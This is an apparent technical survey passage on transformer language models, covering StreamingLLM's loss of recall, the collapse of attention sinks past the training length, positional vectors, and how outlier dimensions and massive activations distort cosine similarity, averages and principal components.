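StreamingLLM keeps a model fluent, but the model can't look up text that has left the cache. Perplexity doesn't show this, because a model can predict most words of a book from the preceding page or two. Doubling Llama-2-7B's cache from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens didn't improve perplexity, which rose from 9.08 to 9.59.

Xiao and colleagues measured recall with StreamEval, a test that feeds the model lines of information and regularly asks about an earlier line. They used a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to texts of 32,000 tokens and varied the distance between the answer and the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four cache sizes, each including the four first tokens:

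| Distance in tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.80 | 84.60 | 81.15 | 77.65 |
| 1,840 | 75.30 | 77.15 | 76.40 | 73.80 |
| 2,300 | 0.00 | 61.60 | 50.10 | 40.50 |
| 4,600 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 62.75 | 46.90 |
| 13,800 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28.50 |
| 18,400 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy drops to zero once the answer is too far back to be in the cache. A larger cache extends the range but lowers accuracy on nearby lines, from 85.80% to 77.65% at a distance of 460 tokens.

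In principle, some of the deleted information could survive. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes a transformer as a grid of tokens and layers in which information flows from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. A token still in the cache may therefore hold information from an evicted one. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) explains that a window of $w$ tokens can pass information across $\ell w$ tokens in $\ell$ layers, which is about 65,000 tokens for a 32-layer model with a window of 2,048. Yet the StreamEval model recalled nothing at 2,300 tokens. It was trained with full attention, which does little to encourage copying old facts into newer tokens.

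The loss also affects ordinary tasks. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about long stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 18.7 when it received the first 1,750 and last 1,750 tokens of each input. StreamingLLM scored 11.6 with the first four tokens and 3,496 recent ones. When Xiao and colleagues kept 1,750 of each, the score rose to 18.2. Keeping only four first tokens is enough to stabilize attention, but the model still loses the beginning of the story.

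A newer model has the same limitation. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) tests Qwen3-8B on 16 long-text tasks from LongBench. The average score is 46.17 with the full cache and 31.25 with StreamingLLM limited to 128 tokens per layer. On Musique, which requires combining facts from several documents, the score falls from 33.2 to 6.88. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it falls only from 65.82 to 62.56, perhaps because the model can answer many of the questions without the text. Four methods that keep the tokens they estimate to be most important average between 38 and 39 with the same amount of memory, recovering about half of the loss.

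## Do the first tokens keep hidden states steady beyond the training length?

The first tokens keep hidden states steady only in the narrow sense that the first token's own hidden state is the same at any length. In most models, however, tokens past the training length (the longest text the model saw in training) no longer attend to the first token as usual, and prediction fails even though that token is still in the cache. Some models trained with window attention stay stable at positions the first tokens can't influence, so the dependence on first tokens comes from training.

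### What stays the same at any length

Because the first token attends only to itself, its hidden state is the same in a text of ten tokens or a million. Some methods for long texts change the rotary encoding or multiply all attention scores by a constant. These methods don't change the first token's hidden state, because its attention weight on itself is always 1.

The hidden state of a later token, such as token 500, depends on the tokens before it but doesn't change when text is added after it. Any problem that appears as the text grows must therefore arise at the new positions, in how they attend to earlier ones.

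With rotary encoding, position affects an attention score only through the distance between tokens, so a rule such as "three places back" carries over to any length. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained one-layer models on texts of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed number of places back. Attention peaked at the right place in every test, at lengths of up to 48 tokens. The first token gets no such benefit, because its distance from the newest token keeps growing. Past the training length, each new token attends to it at a distance that never occurred in training.

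### How the sink's share shrinks

Suppose that in some head the first token's score exceeds that of each of the other $n-1$ tokens by a fixed advantage $g$. Its share of the attention is then

$$a = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

| Text length | Sink share at $g = 8$ | $g$ needed for a 42% share |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 42% | 8.0 |
| 131,072 | 2.2% | 11.5 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.3% | 13.5 |

To hold the share level from 4,096 to 1,048,576 tokens, $g$ has to rise by $\ln 256$, or about 5.5.

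This idealised calculation assumes one head whose other tokens all have the same score. Singh and colleagues prove a more general version for the token a head has learned to select. If $g$ is the smallest gap between that token's score and any other token's, the formula gives a lower bound on the selected token's share of attention. The bound was loose in their small models, but a curve of the same shape explained 91 to 94% of the variation in the inverse of the share.

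One remedy is to multiply all attention scores by a factor that grows with $\ln n$. YaRN, a method for extending rotary encoding to longer texts, and the Qwen models both use such a factor. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which $\ln n$ is the critical rate. If the factor grows more slowly, all tokens collapse to a single direction, and if it grows faster, they stop exchanging information. Between 4,096 and 1,048,576 tokens the factor grows by two thirds, which raises an advantage of 8 to 13.3 and keeps the sink share at 37%. The right rate varies between heads, though. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that it depends on how many other tokens score close to the top one, which is why earlier analyses found rates from $(\log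 n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$.

An advantage of 8 is realistic for a model within its training length. Xiao and colleagues measured sink shares above one half in Llama-2-7B at 4,096 tokens, which requires an advantage of at least 8.3.

Measurements at several lengths are rare. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about one million parameters on 96-token texts and tested them on longer ones. The average sink share in the standard model fell from 0.316 at 96 tokens to 0.126 at 768. With $g$ set to match the share at 96 tokens, the formula predicts about 0.08 at 768, so the share fell less than predicted. This is probably because the average includes heads that put nearly all their attention on the sink, and their sink share drops little as the text grows.

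Rizwan and colleagues attribute the fall in the sink's share of attention mostly to arithmetic. Relative to an equal share, the sink's attention grew from 30 times to 97 times. Their figures are rough, because three training runs of the same design gave sink shares of 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405 at 96 tokens.

### A collapse that dilution doesn't explain

In larger models, the sink share falls much faster than the formula predicts once the text passes the training length. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured attention to the first tokens in texts up to twice the training length. The predicted shares in the table below come from the formula, with $g$ fixed at the value that matches the share within the training length.

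| Model | Training length | Share within it | 1 to 1.5 times: measured | Predicted | 1.5 to 2 times: measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8,192 | 0.467 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| Yi-9B | 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.344 | 0.43 | 0.056 | 0.35 |
| TinyLlama without position encoding | 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |

For Llama-3-8B the matching advantage is 7.9, but it would have to drop to about 4.3 to produce a share of 0.005 in the last stretch. Averaging over heads can't explain the gap, because the average share across heads with different fixed advantages would fall more slowly than the formula predicts, so the advantage itself must have shrunk. At twice the training length, perplexity had risen from 6.74 to more than 1,000 in Llama-3-8B, from 7.08 to 103 in Yi-9B and from 11.75 to 351 in the TinyLlama model.

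In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on the geometry of keys and queries. They studied Llama-3-8B most closely and checked the results on Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. A head's keys form one tight cluster and its queries form another. The two clusters point in partly opposite directions, so an ordinary key and query have a negative dot product. The sink's key is very short, so its dot product with any query is close to zero. Because the other scores are negative, a score near zero is enough to give the sink most of the attention.

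Rotary encoding gradually spreads these clusters as the text gets longer. Within the training length, the model places them so that rotation pushes keys and queries further out of alignment, which protects the sink. Past the training length (2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for the other two), keys and queries start to become more aligned, and the clusters eventually overlap. The sink's score can hardly change, because its key is short and has a small dot product with any query. The other tokens' scores rise, so $g$ shrinks.

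Wertheimer and colleagues conclude that transformers break down on long inputs because the sink breaks down. They propose RoPE-ID, which rotates some of each head's coordinates quickly and leaves the others unrotated. The unrotated coordinates keep the clusters apart at any length, while the fast ones reach their full overlap within the training length, so the model learns to handle it. On LongBench and RULER, two sets of long-text tasks, models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that used RoPE-ID handled longer inputs better than models with earlier tuning-free methods. This supports the geometric account but doesn't isolate the sink's effect, because RoPE-ID also keeps the scores of all other tokens within their trained range. Rotation can't be the whole cause either, since the TinyLlama model in the table has no rotary encoding and also loses its sink.

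Attention to ordinary tokens changes just as abruptly. *Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding* (2026) tests whether small models trained on 2,048 tokens can find one fact in a long text. At 3,072 tokens, nearly all of them scored exactly zero, whatever their position encoding. Attention entropy rose from 0.54 to 0.85, where 1 means attention is spread evenly over all tokens. If entropy was divided by $\ln n$, as is usual, attention went from the equivalent of an even spread over about 60 tokens to one over about 900, though the text was only 50% longer.

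### LM-Infinite and its three causes

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, looked for quantities that leave their trained range when a text gets too long. They worked mainly with Llama-2, which has a training length of 4,096 tokens, and identified three causes of failure:

- **Unseen distances.** They prove that a head with relative position encoding needs ever larger attention scores to tell ever more distances apart. In Llama-2, the largest scores rose well above their usual level once texts exceeded 4,096 tokens.
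- **Too many tokens.** If the scores stay bounded, attention entropy grows without limit as the text gets longer. In Llama-2 it rose roughly with the logarithm of the length.
- **Missing first tokens.** In a plot of hidden states after the second layer, roughly the first 25 tokens lie in two regions far from the thousands of later ones. A window that drops these tokens removes value vectors that later attention outputs depend on.

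Massive activations may account for much of the third finding, because they first appear in Llama-2-7B in the output of that same layer.

LM-Infinite addresses all three causes without further training. Each token attends to a few tokens at the start of the text and to the most recent ones, up to the training length $L$. Anywhere from 5 to 100 first tokens work about equally well. The method also caps the distance used in the position encoding:

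$$d' = \min(d, L)$$

The cap changes only the first tokens' distances, because every other visible token is already within range. Han and colleagues keep the recent tokens' distances unchanged and treat the first tokens as always $L$ tokens away, whereas StreamingLLM renumbers the whole cache.

They report these perplexities on scientific papers:

| Model | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
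| LLaMA-7B (trained on 2K) | 3.8 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 68,000 | 49,000 |
| with LM-Infinite | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B (trained on 4K) | 3.4 | 3.8 | 8,500 | no valid number | no valid number |
| with LM-Infinite | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.5 |

The difference between perplexities in the thousands and in single digits is beyond doubt, but the smaller differences mean little. At 2,000 tokens, LM-Infinite should change nothing in Llama-2 because all tokens and distances are within range, yet the two perplexities are 3.4 and 4.3. A perplexity of 1.0 would mean LLaMA predicted almost every token of a paper with certainty. Few papers reach the longest lengths, and the results vary more there.

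Han and colleagues also ran Llama-2 on 200 million tokens of papers joined end to end. Its loss stayed level, but each token attended only to the first few tokens and the last 4,096.

They also tested each part of the method separately. When LLaMA could attend only to the first tokens and a recent window but used the true distances, its loss rose sharply right after the training length. When they capped the distances but let every token attend to the whole text, the loss climbed steadily. The loss stayed level only when they used both measures. Keeping the first tokens visible is therefore not enough, because later tokens must also attend to them at a distance familiar from training and without too many other tokens competing for attention.

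### Positional vectors

To see what happens to the hidden states themselves, Dong and colleagues separated the part that depends on position from the part that depends on content. They ran each model on about 32,000 texts and averaged the hidden states at each layer $\ell$ and position $t$:

$$p_{\ell,t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} h^{(s)}_{\ell,t}, \qquad c^{(s)}_{\ell,t} = h^{(s)}_{\ell,t} - p_{\ell,t}$$

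Here $h^{(s)}$ is the hidden state in text $s$. The average $p_{\ell,t}$ is the positional vector, and the remainder $c$ carries the content. They split the positional vector again, into its mean over all positions in the training length and an offset from that mean:

$$p_{\ell,t} = u_\ell + m_{\ell,t}$$

If every text begins with the same start marker, the first token's hidden state has no content part and equals its positional vector.

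Most of their experiments use versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They trained each version on another 50 billion tokens in texts of 2,048 tokens, varying the position encoding and the attention window. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinct positional vectors, but by the seventh layer every position did. In a model with a 512-token attention window, the number of distinct vectors grew by 512 with every layer. The position signal seems to start at the first tokens and spread through attention.

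To test this, Dong and colleagues removed parts of the value vectors of tokens 1 to 4 or of tokens 4 to 256. They compared the positional vectors of all tokens after the 256th with the originals using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change in direction.

| Part removed | Tokens | No position encoding: similarity | Perplexity | Rotary: similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1 | 7.56 | 1 | 6.06 |
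| Whole value | 1 to 4 | −0.16 | over 1,000 | 0.84 | 11.98 |
| Whole value | 4 to 256 | 0.98 | 8.97 | 0.99 | 6.44 |
| Positional vector | 1 to 4 | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.85 | 12.28 |
| Positional vector | 4 to 256 | 0.91 | 13.36 | 0.99 | 6.24 |
| Offset only | 1 to 4 | −0.18 | over 1,000 | 0.17 | over 1,000 |
| Offset only | 4 to 256 | 0.90 | 10.23 | 0.99 | 6.11 |
| Content | 1 to 4 | 1.00 | 8.20 | 1.00 | 6.63 |
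| Content | 4 to 256 | 0.95 | 10.55 | 0.96 | 6.85 |

In the model without position encoding, the positional part of the first four tokens matters far more than that of the next 250. Without the first four tokens' positional part, later positional vectors no longer resemble the originals and the model stops working. Dong and colleagues therefore call the first tokens anchors.

The rotary model gives much weaker support. Removing the first tokens' entire values only doubles its perplexity and leaves later positional vectors largely intact. Removing just the offset is far more harmful. This is odd if the harm comes from missing information, because removing the entire values removes the offset too.

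The small value vectors of sinks probably explain this. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, its offset must nearly cancel the mean $u_\ell$. Deleting the offset leaves $u_\ell$ in place, which gives the sink a value vector of ordinary size. Every head then adds that vector in proportion to its sink share, which is large. If this is right, the model fails because of the added vector, and the loss of a position signal matters little.

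Three larger models, all with rotary encoding, show the same pattern:

| Model | Unchanged perplexity | First tokens' values removed | Only their offset removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 16.27 | over 1,000 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 8.03 | over 1,000 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 217 |

In Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, removing the first tokens' values leaves later positional vectors with a similarity of 0.98 to the originals. These models hardly use what the first tokens contain, but they still need those tokens as a place to send attention. The experiment did not change that attention.

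### Past the training length

In the TinyLlama model without position encoding, the sink pattern and the usual decline of attention with distance both disappear right after position 2,048. The positional vectors also change quickly there. This model has no rotary angles that could leave their trained range, so the change must come from the hidden states.

Dong and colleagues tried to repair the model by multiplying its attention scores by a constant. One version rescaled every score. The other rescaled only the scores between the first tokens and the rest, which manually adjusts how much more attention the sink gets than other tokens. Perplexity within the training length was about 7.5.

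| Text length | Factor | All scores rescaled | Only scores with first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.2 | 8.95 | 9.82 |
| 8,192 | 1.3 | 17.87 | 32.78 |

At twice the training length, rescaling the attention to a handful of tokens works almost as well as rescaling all the attention. This is the best evidence that the first tokens control how the later ones behave. At four times the training length it works much less well, so attention among the other tokens matters too. The rescaling factors at both lengths are larger than those given by the logarithmic rule, which are 1.09 at twice the training length and 1.18 at four times.

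Rescaling also stretches the positional vectors. Position 4,096 gets a vector much like the one a position near 2,048 had before, so the model works with vectors similar to those from its training. Dynamic NTK, which slows the rotation in rotary encoding as texts grow, has the same effect on the rotary version of TinyLlama and keeps its perplexity at 6.00 for 4,096 tokens and 6.78 for 8,192. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2024) similarly reports that attention under such methods resembles attention in models trained on longer texts.

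Dong and colleagues tested this more directly by stretching the positional vectors. At the fourth layer, they subtracted each token's positional vector and added one from the stretched series, leaving the first four tokens unchanged. For the model without position encoding, perplexity on long books at about 4,000 tokens fell from over 1,000 to 15.58, though it rose from 11.92 to 13.54 within the training length. Unfamiliar positional vectors are therefore a cause of the failure in that model, and changing them at one layer can undo most of it.

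### Are the first tokens anchors?

The models with window attention are the clearest test. One TinyLlama version has no position encoding and a window of 80 tokens. Information can travel at most about 1,760 tokens through its 22 layers, so nothing about the first token can reach position 3,000. Yet the model's perplexity stays stable up to 8,192 tokens, four times its training length.

The version with a 512-token window and no position encoding fails, with a perplexity of 714 at about 4,000 tokens. Information can travel about 11,000 tokens in that model, so a signal from the first tokens still reaches positions far past 2,048, but in a form that never occurred in training. The first tokens' influence may even make these later positions unlike those in training. The 80-token model avoids this problem because positions from about 1,760 to 2,048 were already out of the first tokens' reach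 in training, and all later positions have the same positional vector as these.

A third version, which combines the 512-token window with rotary encoding, also stays stable. Rotary encoding supplies distances directly, so learning a position signal that spreads from the start of the text may have helped this model little. In both stable models, positional vectors past the training length closely resemble those within it. A model's stability past that length evidently depends on stable positional vectors, and keeping the first tokens visible is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep those vectors stable.

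The context lengths used in training also affect how strongly a model uses its first tokens as sinks, as Barbero and colleagues and Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed. But a model with a clearly visible sink can still fail when there are unfamiliar gaps in position. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a four-digit code in long texts and asked models to recall it. With 32,000 tokens of harmless filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered almost perfectly. When Liu masked the filler, so that the model saw only the first tokens, the code and the question at their original positions, accuracy fell by 46 points. Masking removes nearly all the tokens that compete with the sink for attention, so dilution can't explain the drop. Liu attributes it to long stretches of missing positions, which don't occur in training. The effect was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

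Some changes in hidden states with length are unrelated to sinks. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, measured the first layer's attention output in Llama-3.2-1B. As texts get longer, attention averages over more tokens, so its output varies less from text to text. For random tokens without position encoding, the standard deviation fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, which would make it 16 times smaller in a text 256 times as long. It also fell clearly for real sentences, even at lengths seen in training. In Llama-2-7B, the sink forms only from the third layer on. If Llama-3.2-1B is similar, its hidden states already depend on length in layers too early for a sink to steady them.

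In toy models trained on up to 16 tokens, Li and colleagues partly corrected this shift by normalizing the attention output. Accuracy on a lookup task at 2,048 tokens rose from 52.9% to 57.7%, so the shift explains only part of the failure.

The anchor claim therefore holds best for models without position encoding, where the first tokens do seem to be the source of the position signal. For rotary models, which include most current ones, the evidence supports only the claim that they need a working sink. Even that evidence is thin for long contexts. The rescaling and window experiments all use models with 1.1 billion parameters, and the larger models in the collapse measurements have training lengths of at most 8,192 tokens. Rizwan and colleagues found published sink measurements up to 128,000 tokens but none at one million, a context length that developers now advertise. A model trained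 on texts that long could have learned the larger advantage that the formula requires, and measuring its sink share at several lengths would show whether it has.

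## How do a few huge values distort averages, similarities and principal components?

Averages, cosine similarities and principal components all give more weight to larger numbers, so a few huge values can almost determine the result. Outlier dimensions distort these statistics through a handful of coordinates, while massive activations distort them through one or two hidden states with very large norms. Only the distortion from massive activations changes with the length of the text.

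### How outlier dimensions dominate cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two hidden states $u$ and $v$ is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that random pairs of tokens in BERT and GPT-2 have surprisingly high cosine similarities, a property known as anisotropy. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used the sum above to find which coordinates cause it. They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from 128-token Wikipedia texts. A coordinate's share is its average term divided by the average similarity. If all 768 coordinates of these models contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

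| Model and layer | Average similarity | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

No coordinate dominates in Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 coordinates. In XLNet's last layer, by contrast, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top five coordinates, the average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four transformers.

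A large coordinate that never changed would raise all similarities, but the differences between pairs would still depend on the other coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore measured how much of the variation in similarity they could still explain after deleting the top coordinate. They could explain 2.8% in XLNet's last layer, 4.6% in BERT's layer 11 and 57% in RoBERTa's last layer, compared with 99.8% in Word2Vec. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% with one coordinate deleted and 23% with three. (The printed results for three and five deleted coordinates are identical in every transformer layer, which looks like a copying error, so the 23% may belong to five.) So in the worst layers, a list of the most similar tokens depends almost entirely on one coordinate.

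They tried several corrections and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. The most successful was standardizing, which subtracts each coordinate's mean $\mu_i$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Standardizing the coordinates improved agreement with the human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary a lot from token to token. Replacing values with their ranks helped in every layer, but often less than standardizing. Without a correction, the last layers seemed to have lost much of the words' meaning. After standardizing, they matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers, so the apparent loss was an artefact of the measure.

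Their data also contain massive activations, although the term did not exist yet. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, while pairs of tokens from other positions average 0.62. Only about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token, too few to change the overall average much.

Euclidean distance is more sensitive, because one very long vector is far from all the others. In GPT-2's layer 9, the remaining coordinates explain 99% of the variation in distances after the highest-variance coordinate is deleted, but only 0.2% after several are deleted. This fits a massive activation spread over two or three coordinates, because any one of them is enough to keep the first tokens far from the rest. GPT-2's Euclidean distances in the middle layers therefore probably reflect massive activations rather than outlier dimensions.

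### What the outlier dimensions do

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found BERT's outlier dimensions by examining its weights. Each BERT layer ends with LayerNorm, which is similar to RMSNorm but also adds a learned constant to each coordinate. LayerNorm's learned parameters for coordinates 308 and 381 are unusually large in at least half of the layers. Up to 95% of tokens have abnormally large values in these coordinates.

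Setting BERT's two outlier dimensions to zero in all 12 layers changes only 48 parameters, but it raises the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing two random dimensions instead raises it to 2.31. In RoBERTa, zeroing both outlier dimensions raises the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time in the last four layers and found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2 and XLNet barely affect predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues found larger effects, mostly because they zeroed the coordinates in every layer. When they zeroed them only in BERT's last layer, the model kept working. An analyst should therefore correct a copy of the hidden states and leave the running model unchanged.

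Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that the size of the outlier values in BERT and RoBERTa correlates with how often a token appeared in the training data. A high cosine similarity may therefore partly mean that two words are similarly common. For coordinate 381 of BERT, the correlation peaks in layers 4 to 6, the same layers where removing the coordinate does the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation is strongest in the early layers but removal does the most damage in the late ones, so frequency explains the damage less well.

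The correlation also can't explain outlier dimensions in general. Puccetti and colleagues found them in an image model, which has no vocabulary of common and rare tokens. They found none in the speech model Wav2Vec, but *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports coordinates with very large averages in the related wav2vec2. The results may differ because Puccetti and colleagues counted a coordinate only if removing it clearly harmed accuracy, while the later paper's only criterion was size.

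In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layers of eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They call a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median size over 50,000 texts is within the top 1% of all values in the layer. A few huge values barely change a median, so this definition excludes massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens. Each model has between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, most of which are not outliers in earlier layers.

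In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions push predictions towards frequent tokens such as "the", and the other coordinates have to outweigh this when a rarer word fits. Zeroing 36 coordinates in Pythia-12B lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Puccetti and colleagues had found the opposite in BERT, which predicted common words more often without its outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and in how outlier dimensions are defined may explain this.

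### Cosine similarity in newer models

High similarity between unrelated tokens is still common. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measures it in BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3, SmolLM3 and XGLM models. The average similarity of random pairs exceeds 0.85 at mid-depth in every model and reaches 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. In four of the five families, the average rises early, stays high and drops sharply in the last two layers.

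A few first tokens could not produce that curve, even though it looks much like the rise, plateau and fall of massive activations. If 1% of tokens had massive activations, 98% of random pairs would contain none. Ordinary tokens in these models must share some large coordinates, unless the sample contained an unusually high proportion of first tokens.

Such high similarities can make comparisons between models uninformative. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares twelve models by correlating their tables of cosine distances. The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlates with the other eleven at only 0.17 to 0.25, and with its own chat version at 0.19. According to the paper, the distances in this model are so compressed that rounding errors and differences in tokenization outweigh the signal. If so, the low correlations are not evidence that Gemma represents emotions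 differently.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tests whether concentrated variance makes cosine similarity less useful. It compares 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models with up to 7 billion parameters, scoring each measure by its rank correlation with the correct labels.

In ten of the nineteen models, no single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. Cosine similarity scored 0.602 on average in these models, and the best alternative scored only 0.001 higher. In the other nine, cosine similarity scored 0.324 and the best alternative scored 0.055 higher. The alternatives that helped used ranks or absolute differences, which limit the influence of a single large coordinate. Most models trained specifically for sentence similarity were in the first group, while Qwen2.5-7B and most other plain language models were in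 the second.

Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance. In the second group, the score for cosine similarity rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over it shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%, so the high-variance directions seem to cause the problem. In the first group, removing the high-variance directions lowered the score by 0.014, because they carried useful information there.

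The study doesn't show whether outlier dimensions or massive activations are responsible. Parupudi treats the two as the same phenomenon. Several of the sentence vectors are averages over tokens, and if the average includes the first token, a massive activation there can dominate the whole vector.

### One very long vector in an average

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tried to compare related words across models by averaging the hidden states of each word's tokens. The averages had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, even random ones. The researchers traced this to a single early token and left the first position out of all later averages.

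A short calculation gives the same result. Suppose that the first token's hidden state is $r$ times as long as each of $T$ others and is the same in two texts. Let $\rho$ be the length of the other tokens' average, relative to a single ordinary token. If the ordinary parts of the two texts are perpendicular to each other and to the first token, their averages have the cosine similarity

$$\cos=\frac{r^2}{r^2+\rho^2T^2}$$

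With $r=100$, $\rho=0.5$ and only four ordinary tokens, this is 0.9996, although the ordinary parts have nothing in common.

Shi and colleagues found a nearly constant vector in Qwen3-4B, so it is realistic to assume that the first token is the same in both texts. Something similar happens in image models. In *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) compared the intermediate values of SigLIP's feed-forward blocks between different images. The patches with the largest values had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.26 for ordinary patches.

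Averages of single coordinates are just as misleading. In LLaMA2-7B, coordinate 1415 is about 2,557 at the first token. That one value raises the coordinate's mean over 4,096 tokens by 0.62, which is about three times the median magnitude of a value. Over 64 tokens, it raises the mean by 40.

### Why the middle layers look compressed

Earlier work found that hidden states in a model's middle layers seem to concentrate in very few directions, a pattern called a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a massive activation is enough to create one.

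Write the hidden states of a text at one layer as a table $X$ with one row $x_i$ per token. Its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ measure how much of the table lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and their squares add up to the total squared length of all rows. The share of direction $j$ is $p_j=\sigma_j^2/\sum_k\sigma_k^2$, and the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

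Entropy is close to zero when one direction holds nearly everything. Principal component analysis uses the same decomposition after subtracting each column's mean.

The proof needs only one fact, that no direction $v$ of length one can hold more squared length than $\sigma_1^2$. Choose the direction of the first token, $v=x_1/\lVert x_1\rVert$, and add up the squared length of every row along it:

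$$\sigma_1^2\;\ge\;\lVert Xv\rVert^2=\lVert x_1\rVert^2+\sum_{i\ge2}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i=M+\alpha R$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the first token, $M$ is the first token's squared length, and $R$ is the total squared length of the others. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. Dividing by the total $M+R$ gives

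$$p_1\ge\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

In the LLaMA2-7B example from earlier, the first token's hidden state has length 2,968 and an ordinary token's has length about 26. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the leading direction therefore accounts for at least 93% of the total squared length, even if $\alpha$ is zero. Subtracting column means barely changes this, because over 4,096 tokens it lowers a value of 2,557 by less than 1. A second massive token at a period doesn't add a second large direction, because the hidden states of massive tokens point in almost the same direction.

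Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked the bound in Pythia 410M and LLaMA3 8B and found it nearly exact in the middle layers. They also measured six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems, cutting texts off at 1,024 tokens. Changes in the first token's length from one layer to the next correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy (standard deviation across models 0.18) and more weakly, at 0.58, with changes in the number of sinks one layer later. The proof predicts a strong negative correlation with entropy, so this result confirms that real models have large enough first tokens but adds little about what compression is for.

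In Pythia models with 410 million, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, the first token's large hidden-state norm, the sinks and the low entropy had all appeared by training step 1,000 of 143,000. The previous checkpoint was step 1, so the order in which they appeared is unknown.

The ablations are more informative. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B:

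| | Unchanged | Contribution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the middle layers | 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Share of heads with a first-token sink | 85% to 100% | 0% |
| First token's length relative to others | about 100 times | less than 2 times |

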